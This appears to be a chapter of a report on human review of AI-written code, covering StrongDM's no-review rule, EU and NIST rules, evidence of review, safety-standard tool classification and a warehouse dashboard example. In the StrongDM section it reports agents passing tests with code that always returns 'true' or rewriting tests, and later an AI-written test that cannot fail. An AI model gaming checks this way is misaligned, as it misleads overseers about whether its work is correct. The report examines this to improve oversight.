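### A rule that forbids human review

StrongDM, which sells software for managing access to other systems, gave one of its teams the opposite instruction: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The rule covers everything that team builds, whereas Meta and the Claude Code team let only selected changes merge unread. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by StrongDM's technology chief, McCarthy (2026), gives the reasons. The StrongDM team believed that by late 2024 models had become good enough for long agent sessions to improve a program instead of piling up errors. It also found ordinary tests inadequate, since an agent could pass a narrow test with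 code that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match the code.

The team therefore writes scenarios that describe what a user would do from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. Agents run thousands of these scenarios an hour against working copies of services such as Slack and Jira. The team measures success by "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. An AI model often judges the runs.

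This method can expose faults that reviewers miss when reading code. A scenario in which a customer uses a discount code at 6 p.m. on its last day would reveal the fault hidden in the diff. But someone has to think of that scenario, which takes the same knowledge of the business that a good reviewer needs. An average can also hide a serious failure. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve a code's last day, and all of those fail while the rest succeed, satisfaction is still 99%. Security flaws are even harder to catch because ordinary users rarely trigger them.

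Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) adds that the AI judge may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. McCarthy gives no fault or incident rates that would settle this. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), Willison admired the team's demonstration but found the approach far less interesting at $20,000 a month.

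StrongDM could still name a person who answers for each product, such as whoever designed its scenarios. Customers would find it harder to judge the result. As Stanford Law School points out, a supplier could truthfully explain that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it, but no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score.

### What the AI Act and NIST's framework cover

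Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, so it almost certainly doesn't cover an ordinary coding assistant. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Certain biometric identification systems are the only ones whose results two people must confirm before anyone acts on them.

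An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for one of two reasons. The first is its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not writing software. The second is that the system is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one. The amendments in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), define a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A coding assistant is normally a tool for making a product, not a part of it. There is some room for argument when the product is, say, a brake controller, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give an important role to the provider's intended purpose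 for the system.

Developers can also use an ordinary coding assistant to build a high-risk system, such as recruitment software. Article 14 requires human oversight of that software while employers use it, but doesn't require anyone to read the code before release.

Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. Its response to over-reliance on AI output is modest. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of the tendency, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Awareness may not be enough to find a fault. In the first experiment by Braz and colleagues, most reviewers who had missed the flaw still missed it after learning that the code contained one.

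Under a more general duty in the Act, companies whose developers use coding assistants must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

The US standards agency NIST publishes the Secure Software Development Framework. Under version 1.1, from 2022, organisations decide whether to use code review by people, analysis by tools, or both, and then record and prioritise the issues they find. An organisation could follow this practice using tools alone, so a supplier's statement that it follows the framework is not evidence that a person read the code.

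### Three purposes of a review rule

A rule on human review may be meant to reduce defects, to make a person responsible for each change, or to leave a record for auditors. An approval can achieve the last two without reducing defects. For example, if a lead developer approves 40 AI-written changes in ten minutes without reading any, the company knows whom to hold responsible and the auditor finds no gaps in the record, but every fault in the changes goes live.

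A review can also prevent a defect without leaving a record in the repository, as when a colleague glances at the author's screen and notices the expiry-date problem.

Making someone responsible could reduce defects indirectly if the prospect of blame makes people read more carefully, but only if they have the time and knowledge to find the fault. One developer told Newman and colleagues that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", even though each approval shows who gave it. Responsibility can also discourage a useful check, as some interviewees avoided running an AI review on a colleague's change because they would then have to verify everything it found.

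### What a disclosure label adds

A label such as "[AI-assisted]" is most useful for the audit trail. A team that learns a particular model often mishandles dates can search for that model's changes and re-examine them, but only if it recorded the tool and model version, as OWASP recommends. The Home Office example omits these details.

Labels are less clearly useful during review. Of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed, one would check every condition in human-written code, and another would question whether a wholly AI-written change was the right change at all. Others found disclosures unhelpful or thought it too hard to label how much of a change was AI-written. Labels also become less informative as AI use spreads. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried one, so it could hardly help reviewers decide which changes to read first. Labels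 also don't show whether anyone checked the code.

### What the UK trial's 15% measured

Governments and companies sometimes cite usage figures as evidence of careful review. The press release on the UK government's trial of coding assistants reports that developers used only 15% of AI-generated code "without any edits", and concludes that they were taking care to check and correct it.

The underlying report, the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025), instead measured the share of GitHub Copilot's suggested lines that users accepted. It averaged 15.8% between November 2024 and February 2025, with a month of data missing. Copilot offers suggestions as people type, so users may have ignored many of the other lines without reading them. The report doesn't give the number of accepted lines that developers later edited.

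Even an accurate edit rate would be weak evidence of review. A developer might reword the message "This discount code has expired" without fixing the faulty date comparison behind it, which counts as an edit, while another might study a correct function for half an hour and have no edits to make. A sudden drop in edits might justify a closer look at a team's reviews, but better models would also cause a drop.

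### Evidence that a review took place

Approvals alone do not show an organisation whether its reviews find faults, but people can produce almost any other evidence without reviewing the code carefully.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|
| The approver's identity and independence | An authorised person other than the author approved the change | Two colleagues approve each other's changes unread |
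| Questions and answers in the pull request | Someone considered particular parts of the change | The reviewer posts an AI's questions, and the author posts an AI's answers |
| Checks that the reviewer reran or added | The results don't rest on the author's word | The reviewer reruns tests that repeat the author's mistake |
| A note of what the reviewer examined | The reviewer considered some risks and left others | The reviewer pastes the same note into every review |
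| Results of planted-fault trials | Reviewers find a known share of such faults | The organisation plants only faults that are easy to find |

Comments used to be fairly good evidence that a person had thought about the code, but that is less true now. Among the developers who told Newman and colleagues how they used AI for review, 23% had it generate and post comments automatically, and 13% posted its comments by hand unchanged. A comment under a person's name may therefore contain no human judgement. A question that draws on knowledge from outside the repository, such as "Does marketing know that codes will stop working at midnight?", is more convincing evidence that a person thought about the change.

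One engineering manager in the same study asks authors to run an AI review before they open a pull request, then runs it again to see whether they did. If the second run finds obvious problems, the author probably skipped the first. If it finds none, the author may have studied the findings or told an agent to fix them all.

Planted faults are the only evidence in the table that directly measures detection. Someone outside the team adds a known fault to a copy of a real change, makes sure the copy cannot merge, and puts it in the normal review queue. If reviewers find 12 of 20 faults, their measured detection rate is 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

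The kind of faults planted matters as much as the number. Reviewers in the first experiment by Braz and colleagues found the textbook flaw far more often than the less familiar one, so a team that plants only textbook flaws will overestimate its reviewers. Faults based on the organisation's own past incidents make a fairer test. Managers should also not rank individuals by their results, because that would give reviewers a reason to hunt for planted faults and neglect real ones.

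An easier method is for the auditor to pick a few merged changes at random and ask each approver to explain what the change does, what could go wrong and what they checked. An approver who never opened the diff will struggle to answer, as long as the auditor doesn't announce the selection in advance. For the discount-code change, the auditor would only need to ask what time a code expires on its last day.

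## Applying the review requirement to software that is not safety-critical

Keeping evidence of every review takes time, and a team may ask to be excused because "the tool is not safety-critical". When AI writes the code, "the tool" could mean the AI assistant, the software the team is building, or the systems an agent can reach while building it. One of these can be safety-critical when another is not, as three invented projects show.

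| Project | Where the assistant's mistakes can end up | Is the software safety-critical? | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking software, written with an assistant that only suggests lines in an editor | In the car | Yes | Nothing outside the editor |
| A canteen menu for a hospital's intranet, built by an agent with a login to the medication database | On the menu page | No | Patients' doses |
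| The online shop's discount codes, built by an agent with a test database | At the checkout | No | Made-up orders |

A request for an exemption needs to cover the assistant, the software and the agent's access separately. The braking team's code still needs review even though the assistant that helps write it never runs in the car and is, in that narrow sense, not safety-critical. One mistaken command from the canteen team's agent could change a patient's dose, even though the team's menu page is harmless and a reviewer who read every diff would agree that it is.

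### How safety standards classify tools

Safety engineers faced this problem with compilers, code generators and test programs long before AI assistants existed. They assess each use of a tool under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, describes the first step, which is to rate the tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if a tool failure could neither put a safety-related fault into the product nor cause people to miss one, and TI2 otherwise.

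Engineers then estimate how likely they are to prevent or detect the tool's errors. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything less. The two ratings together give a tool confidence level (TCL), as Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* explains in the manual for Reactis, a testing program:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

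A tool at TCL1 needs no further work. At TCL2 or TCL3, the company has to qualify the tool by producing evidence that it is reliable enough for its job, for example through extensive testing. The labels are easy to misread because Siemens describes TCL3 as low confidence, while Reactive Systems describes it as a need for high confidence, but the tool needs qualification under both descriptions.

A coding assistant that writes product code is TI2, so its level depends entirely on error detection. A company could argue that human review and pipeline checks catch the assistant's errors reliably enough for TD1, in which case the assistant needs no qualification. Review alone would be weak support for that argument, because reviewers often miss faults in plain view. The company would need evidence that its tests and other checks catch most of the faults that reviewers miss.

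Detection also depends on the kind of mistake. Reactive Systems separately rated each failure of its own program, Reactis, which can compare a model's behaviour with that of the code based on it. Reporting a difference that doesn't exist is rated TD1, presumably because an engineer will look into it and find nothing. Missing a real difference is rated TD3, and therefore TCL3, because nothing prompts anyone to look. The same applies to AI reviewers, since the code's author can check a false alarm but can't tell a missed fault from a clean result.

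One tool can also catch another's errors. In an example from Wildmoser and colleagues, a Zip program packs product files for release and might corrupt them, so a second program compares the unpacked files with the originals. That check is strong because the two sets of files should match exactly. AI-written code rarely has such an exact reference, so reviewers and tests have to compare it with a requirement, which somebody must have stated correctly.

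Wildmoser and colleagues also found that engineers can't match a vague failure such as "file fault" to a particular check. They suggest going through a tool's output with guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong". In a diff, "too many" might mean an edit that nobody requested, "too few" a missing permission check, and "wrong" a comparison with the wrong deadline. A reviewer can look for each of these more easily than for a failure as vague as "the AI might write bad code".

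IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts development tools into three classes. The definitions and the examples of ordinary tools below come from a presentation for the testing company UL Solutions, *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024). The last column extends the scheme to AI.

| Class | What the tool's errors can do | Ordinary tool | Likely AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
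| T1 | Cannot enter the running program | Text editor | An assistant that summarises meeting notes |
| T2 | Can leave a defect unnoticed but not create one | Static analyser | An AI reviewer that only comments |
| T3 | Can enter the running program | Optimising compiler | A coding assistant or agent |

An AI reviewer that starts fixing what it finds moves from T2 to T3, even if its name and its supplier stay the same.

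EL-Sayed also describes a draft of the standard's third edition, which links the evidence a tool needs to its impact, the importance of the safety function and, as in ISO 26262, the chance of detecting errors. For a tool that generates part of the most critical functions, the minimum evidence required is the lowest of four levels if users can detect errors directly in the tool's input or output, and the highest if they can't.

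Aviation has the simplest rule. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and its companion DO-330 covers tool qualification. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Most projects don't qualify their compiler, because they test the program it produces.

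A tool that turns diagrams into source code for the most critical class of aircraft software has to meet all 76 of DO-330's objectives if nobody reviews that code against the diagrams. Most tools have to meet only 14.

### When the model cannot be qualified

*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) says that qualification of this kind is not currently feasible for large language models. Seres works for Astra Labs, which offers an AI product for this market, and has a commercial interest in an approach that avoids qualification. But if Seres is right, the safety argument depends entirely on verifying the model's output, and an engineer can't make that argument without showing that the verification took place. Seres therefore recommends tracing every AI-generated item and tracking whether anyone has reviewed it.

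An approval on a pull request would be weak evidence for this purpose. An assessor would also want to know which requirement the reviewer checked the code against and what the result was.

Verification doesn't require a person to read every line. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* explains that under the aviation rules, a team can combine reviews, analyses and other tools, provided that together they meet every objective for the output. But if the team uses an AI reviewer and relies on its "no faults found" result without verifying it, the reviewer has replaced a required process and needs qualification itself.

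Tests need the same scrutiny. Seres describes an AI-written test for a temperature sensor that can never fail, because it gets its expected value by calling the function it is supposed to test.

The car-parts maker AUMOVIO and Amazon's cloud business have tried to make verification more independent. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant for automotive code with separate commands to generate, edit and verify. They argue that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". An agent can run the verification, but the developer can also run it at any time on any code. In a two-week pilot with nine developers, verify was the most-used command, and developers also ran it on code they had written themselves.

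The check is independent of the agent only in that the developer starts it. The developer's command applies the same rules that the agent uses internally, so both checks miss any fault the rules don't describe. The rules are text patterns, so they can't detect faults that require following data through the program. Under these rules, the generated C code scored better than the engineers' own production code. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to the features the checkers score highly, not to better code, and say that production use still requires established analysis tools.

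Slotosch (2025), who also worked on the Zip example, goes much further in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*. The proposal is a set of tools for ISO 26262 in which AI designs the architecture, writes the code and tests, and carries out reviews. Each AI tool is classified, and traditional measures such as static analysis and code coverage validate its output. The process would involve "only a minimal number of human interventions".

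Slotosch acknowledges that the proposal is mostly theoretical and not based on practical experience. Its weak point is probably that it infers high confidence from traditional measures. The faulty discount-code change had full diff coverage and could have passed a static analyser, so neither measure would have justified TD1 for that kind of error. Someone still has to establish that the requirement is right, and this may be the hardest human intervention to remove.

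### What falls away for ordinary software

Most software is outside these regimes, and even inside them the effort depends on the consequences of failure. ISO 26262 rates the parts of a vehicle from ASIL D, the highest risk, down to ASIL A, and then QM, for quality management. A QM part needs no safety management, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). Ordinary quality work still continues, as the name suggests.

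Medical rules also require less when the risk is lower. IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, sets the fewest requirements for Class A software, whose failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of harm. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on computer software assurance covers programs that manufacturers use in production and quality control. Where a failure would not create a high risk, the guidance allows a shorter record and unscripted testing, in which testers explore the program without written steps.

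For an ordinary internal tool, a team can drop the tool classification, the qualification file and the link from every function to a numbered requirement, but it must keep the protections unrelated to physical safety. An attacker can get into a company's systems through the web page for its canteen menu, a trivial page can leak personal data, and a badly written report can slow down a database that other teams share. The agent's credentials also give it the same access when the task is unimportant.

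The UK government's advice on coding assistants includes safeguards that apply whether or not the software could injure anyone. Computer Weekly reports that the Government Digital Service recommends branch protection, strict separation and auditing of access to production secrets, and deployment in several stages with adequate tests and vulnerability scans.

Public records are unlikely to show how well departments follow such advice. UK central government has to publish transparency records for some of its algorithmic tools, and GOV.UK's index contains 155 records, according to its page *Document type*. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) mainly covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. A coding assistant that only developers use probably meets neither condition, so a department could rely on code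 review and pipeline checks for all its AI-written code without having to publish a record about the assistant.

The standard's guidance also gives an example of why a tool's class depends on its use. An algorithm that turns images of handwriting into text is probably out of scope when a department uses it to digitise an archive. The same algorithm may be in scope when it reads application forms, because it might misread some applicants' handwriting and affect their chances.

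### A dashboard for overdue inspections

Suppose a warehouse company has forklifts, hoists and lifting chains that inspectors must examine regularly. The inspectors enter each result in the official register, which only they may change. A coding agent builds an internal dashboard that reads the register's database and lists every item with an overdue inspection. Supervisors use the list to plan the week, but they check the register itself before letting anyone use a piece of equipment.

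The dashboard is not safety-critical on these facts. If it omits an overdue hoist, the supervisor's look-up in the register should still stop anyone from using the hoist. This classification depends on the supervisor doing the look-up, so the team should record that condition next to it.

The assistant can introduce errors into the dashboard, so it would be a T3 tool if the dashboard were safety-related. Because the dashboard isn't, the company doesn't need to qualify the assistant, and the review can be as light as the consequences of a dashboard error allow.

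The serious risk is that the agent's database account can write to the register, so one wrong command could mark an unexamined hoist as inspected. A supervisor who looked up the hoist would then see the same error, so the look-up would no longer be the safeguard that justified the dashboard's low class. The company should replace that account with one that can only read a copy of the register. The remaining risks would mostly concern privacy and security, since the copy still contains inspectors' names.

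With the access fixed, the review can vary with the change:

| Change | Reviewer | Checks before the merge | Action approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a heading | One developer, possibly the author | Build; a look at the page | None |
| Query that selects overdue items | Another developer and someone from the inspection team | Tests with an item in every status; comparison of the old and new lists | None while the agent can only read a copy |
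| Migration of dates in the register | Another developer, the database administrator and the register's owner | Trial run on a copy; comparison with signed certificates; a practice restore from backup | The owner approves the exact script, and the administrator runs it with temporary write access |

The author can review a wording change only if the organisation's rules allow it, which the UK government's guidance does not.

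Renaming "Items" to "Equipment" is harmless, but replacing "No overdue inspections found" with "All equipment inspected" can mislead users. The dashboard also shows an empty list when the overnight copy fails, and in that case the old text is still literally true, while the new text gives a false assurance. The team should therefore treat any wording that states a conclusion about the equipment as a query change. For the rename, the record would prove only that an authorised account approved the new text and that the program builds, which is enough.

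**The query change.** Someone asks the agent to remove scrapped equipment from the list. It adds the last line of this query:

```sql
SELECT equipment_id, next_due
FROM inspections
WHERE next_due < CURRENT_DATE
  AND status = 'scheduled';
```

The list shrinks from 42 items to 35, and the agent's tests, which use one scheduled item and one scrapped item, pass. Four of the seven missing items were scrapped, but the other three are marked "postponed" and are still in use. The shorter list makes the change look correct, and a developer reading the diff would notice the error only if they knew every status in the register.

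Comparing the old and new lists exposes the fault in minutes, as long as someone from the inspection team has to explain each item that disappeared. Saving the comparison with the pull request provides good evidence that someone accounted for every difference in one day's data, though the comparison can't cover a status the inspectors introduce next year.

The register stores due dates as text with the day first, and the agent proposes a data migration to convert them to proper dates. Its script reads each date with the month first, and tries the day first only if that fails. The script converts "25/03/2026" correctly because there is no 25th month, but it turns "12/01/2026", which means 12 January, into 1 December. An item due on 12 January would show as overdue 323 days late.

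The script runs without an error, but it swaps the day and month of every date up to the 12th of a month, except those where the two numbers are equal. If due dates are spread evenly over the year, the share of wrong dates is

$$\frac{12 \times 12 - 12}{365} = \frac{132}{365} \approx 36\%$$

About half of these move later, which is the dangerous direction.

The migration's deployment log would show which script ran, when and under whose account. Matching row counts would show that the script lost no records, but the counts would match even with a third of the dates wrong. Only the comparison with signed certificates would provide evidence about the dates. If someone compares ten randomly chosen records, the chance that all ten look right despite this fault is about 1% (0.64 to the power of ten). The owner's approval would show who accepted the result. Keeping the original text in a separate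 column would let the company repair the dates later, which reverting the merge would not do.

This migration is also a reason to question the original request. The dashboard's developers could convert the dates in their own copy and leave the register unchanged. A mistake would then affect only a planning list, and the change would need no more scrutiny than the new query.

### When people start to rely on it

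After six months, no one has noticed an error in the dashboard. It opens in a few seconds, while looking up a hoist in the register takes two minutes. Supervisors start to skip the look-up, first on busy days and then altogether. If the dashboard now omits an overdue hoist, nothing stops a crew from using that hoist.

Suppose that 200 inspections a year become overdue and the dashboard omits four of them (2%). If supervisors look up 90% of equipment in the register, and a look-up always reveals the problem, they miss about 0.4 overdue items a year. If they look up only 10%, they miss 3.6. This drop in look-ups raises the risk ninefold without any edit to the code, so there is no diff to review and no check that could fail.

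The list could easily have omitted items from the start. The query selects items with a due date earlier than today. A new hoist that nobody has scheduled for inspection has no due date, so it never appears on the list. While supervisors used the register, this was a minor gap in a planning tool.

The vocabulary of ISO 26262 describes the change well, although the standard applies it to development tools. Supervisors had been detecting errors by checking the register. When they stopped, the dashboard went from something like TD1 to TD3, though the dashboard itself had not changed. Nobody has a reason to notice such a change if the classification records only "internal dashboard, low risk" instead of a testable reason, such as "low risk because supervisors check the register."

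The company can check fairly easily whether supervisors still use the register. It can compare how often they open it with how often equipment goes into use, or ask a few of them what they did that morning. If they no longer use it, the company can accept that the dashboard has become a safety control, and specify, test and review it accordingly. Or it can restore the look-up, for instance by having supervisors enter a reference number from the register before they release equipment. Restoring the look-up is probably cheaper, but it will last only if the register becomes quicker to use.

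### Who sets the class and what should change it

The case against full review of trivial tools is strong. If the warehouse company makes 30 wording changes a month and two people spend ten minutes on each, reviewing headings takes ten hours a month. The inspection team could use that time to compare lists and check certificates. Reviewers who have to approve changes that obviously don't matter may also get into the habit of approving without reading, and do the same when they review the migration.

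However, a low classification is also a convenient excuse for less review. The developers who assign it often benefit because it speeds up their own work, and it tends to stay in place after the facts behind it have changed. Safety standards have had this problem too. EL-Sayed criticises the current edition of IEC 61508 because engineers can place a tool in T1 based on its description, and the tool then gets no risk analysis, even if its errors would affect safety.

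*Culture Clashes*, an engineering paper on AI in safety-critical development, discusses both dangers as over-reliance and unwarranted rejection. It classifies uses of AI by the model's autonomy, the impact of the work, and how well people can observe the model's output. All three vary within the dashboard project. Everyone can see the heading, and nothing depends on it, but a wrong date in the register is very hard to notice and could get someone hurt.

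The objection about wasted attention is therefore right about individual changes, and a team can reasonably approve a change to a heading after a glance. But the team should not exempt everything in a repository because the repository has a low class, which is the kind of excuse the other objection warns about. At Meta, a model scores the risk of each change, but a small team can get much of the benefit from a short list of files and operations that always need more scrutiny, such as queries, migrations and credentials. Someone who would have to deal with the consequences should approve the class. For the dashboard, that is the manager responsible for inspections, not the developer.

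Any of these events should make the company reconsider the class:

- Supervisors release equipment without opening the register.
- Another program starts to act on the list, for example by unlocking forklifts that are not on it.
- The company retires the register or stops training new supervisors to use it.
- The dashboard or the agent gains write access, or starts to handle more personal data.
- Someone uses overdue equipment that the dashboard had failed to list.

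A developer would see a change in access in a diff or a permissions request, but growing reliance on the dashboard doesn't show up in the repository. The inspection manager therefore also needs to ask supervisors how they use the dashboard on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months.
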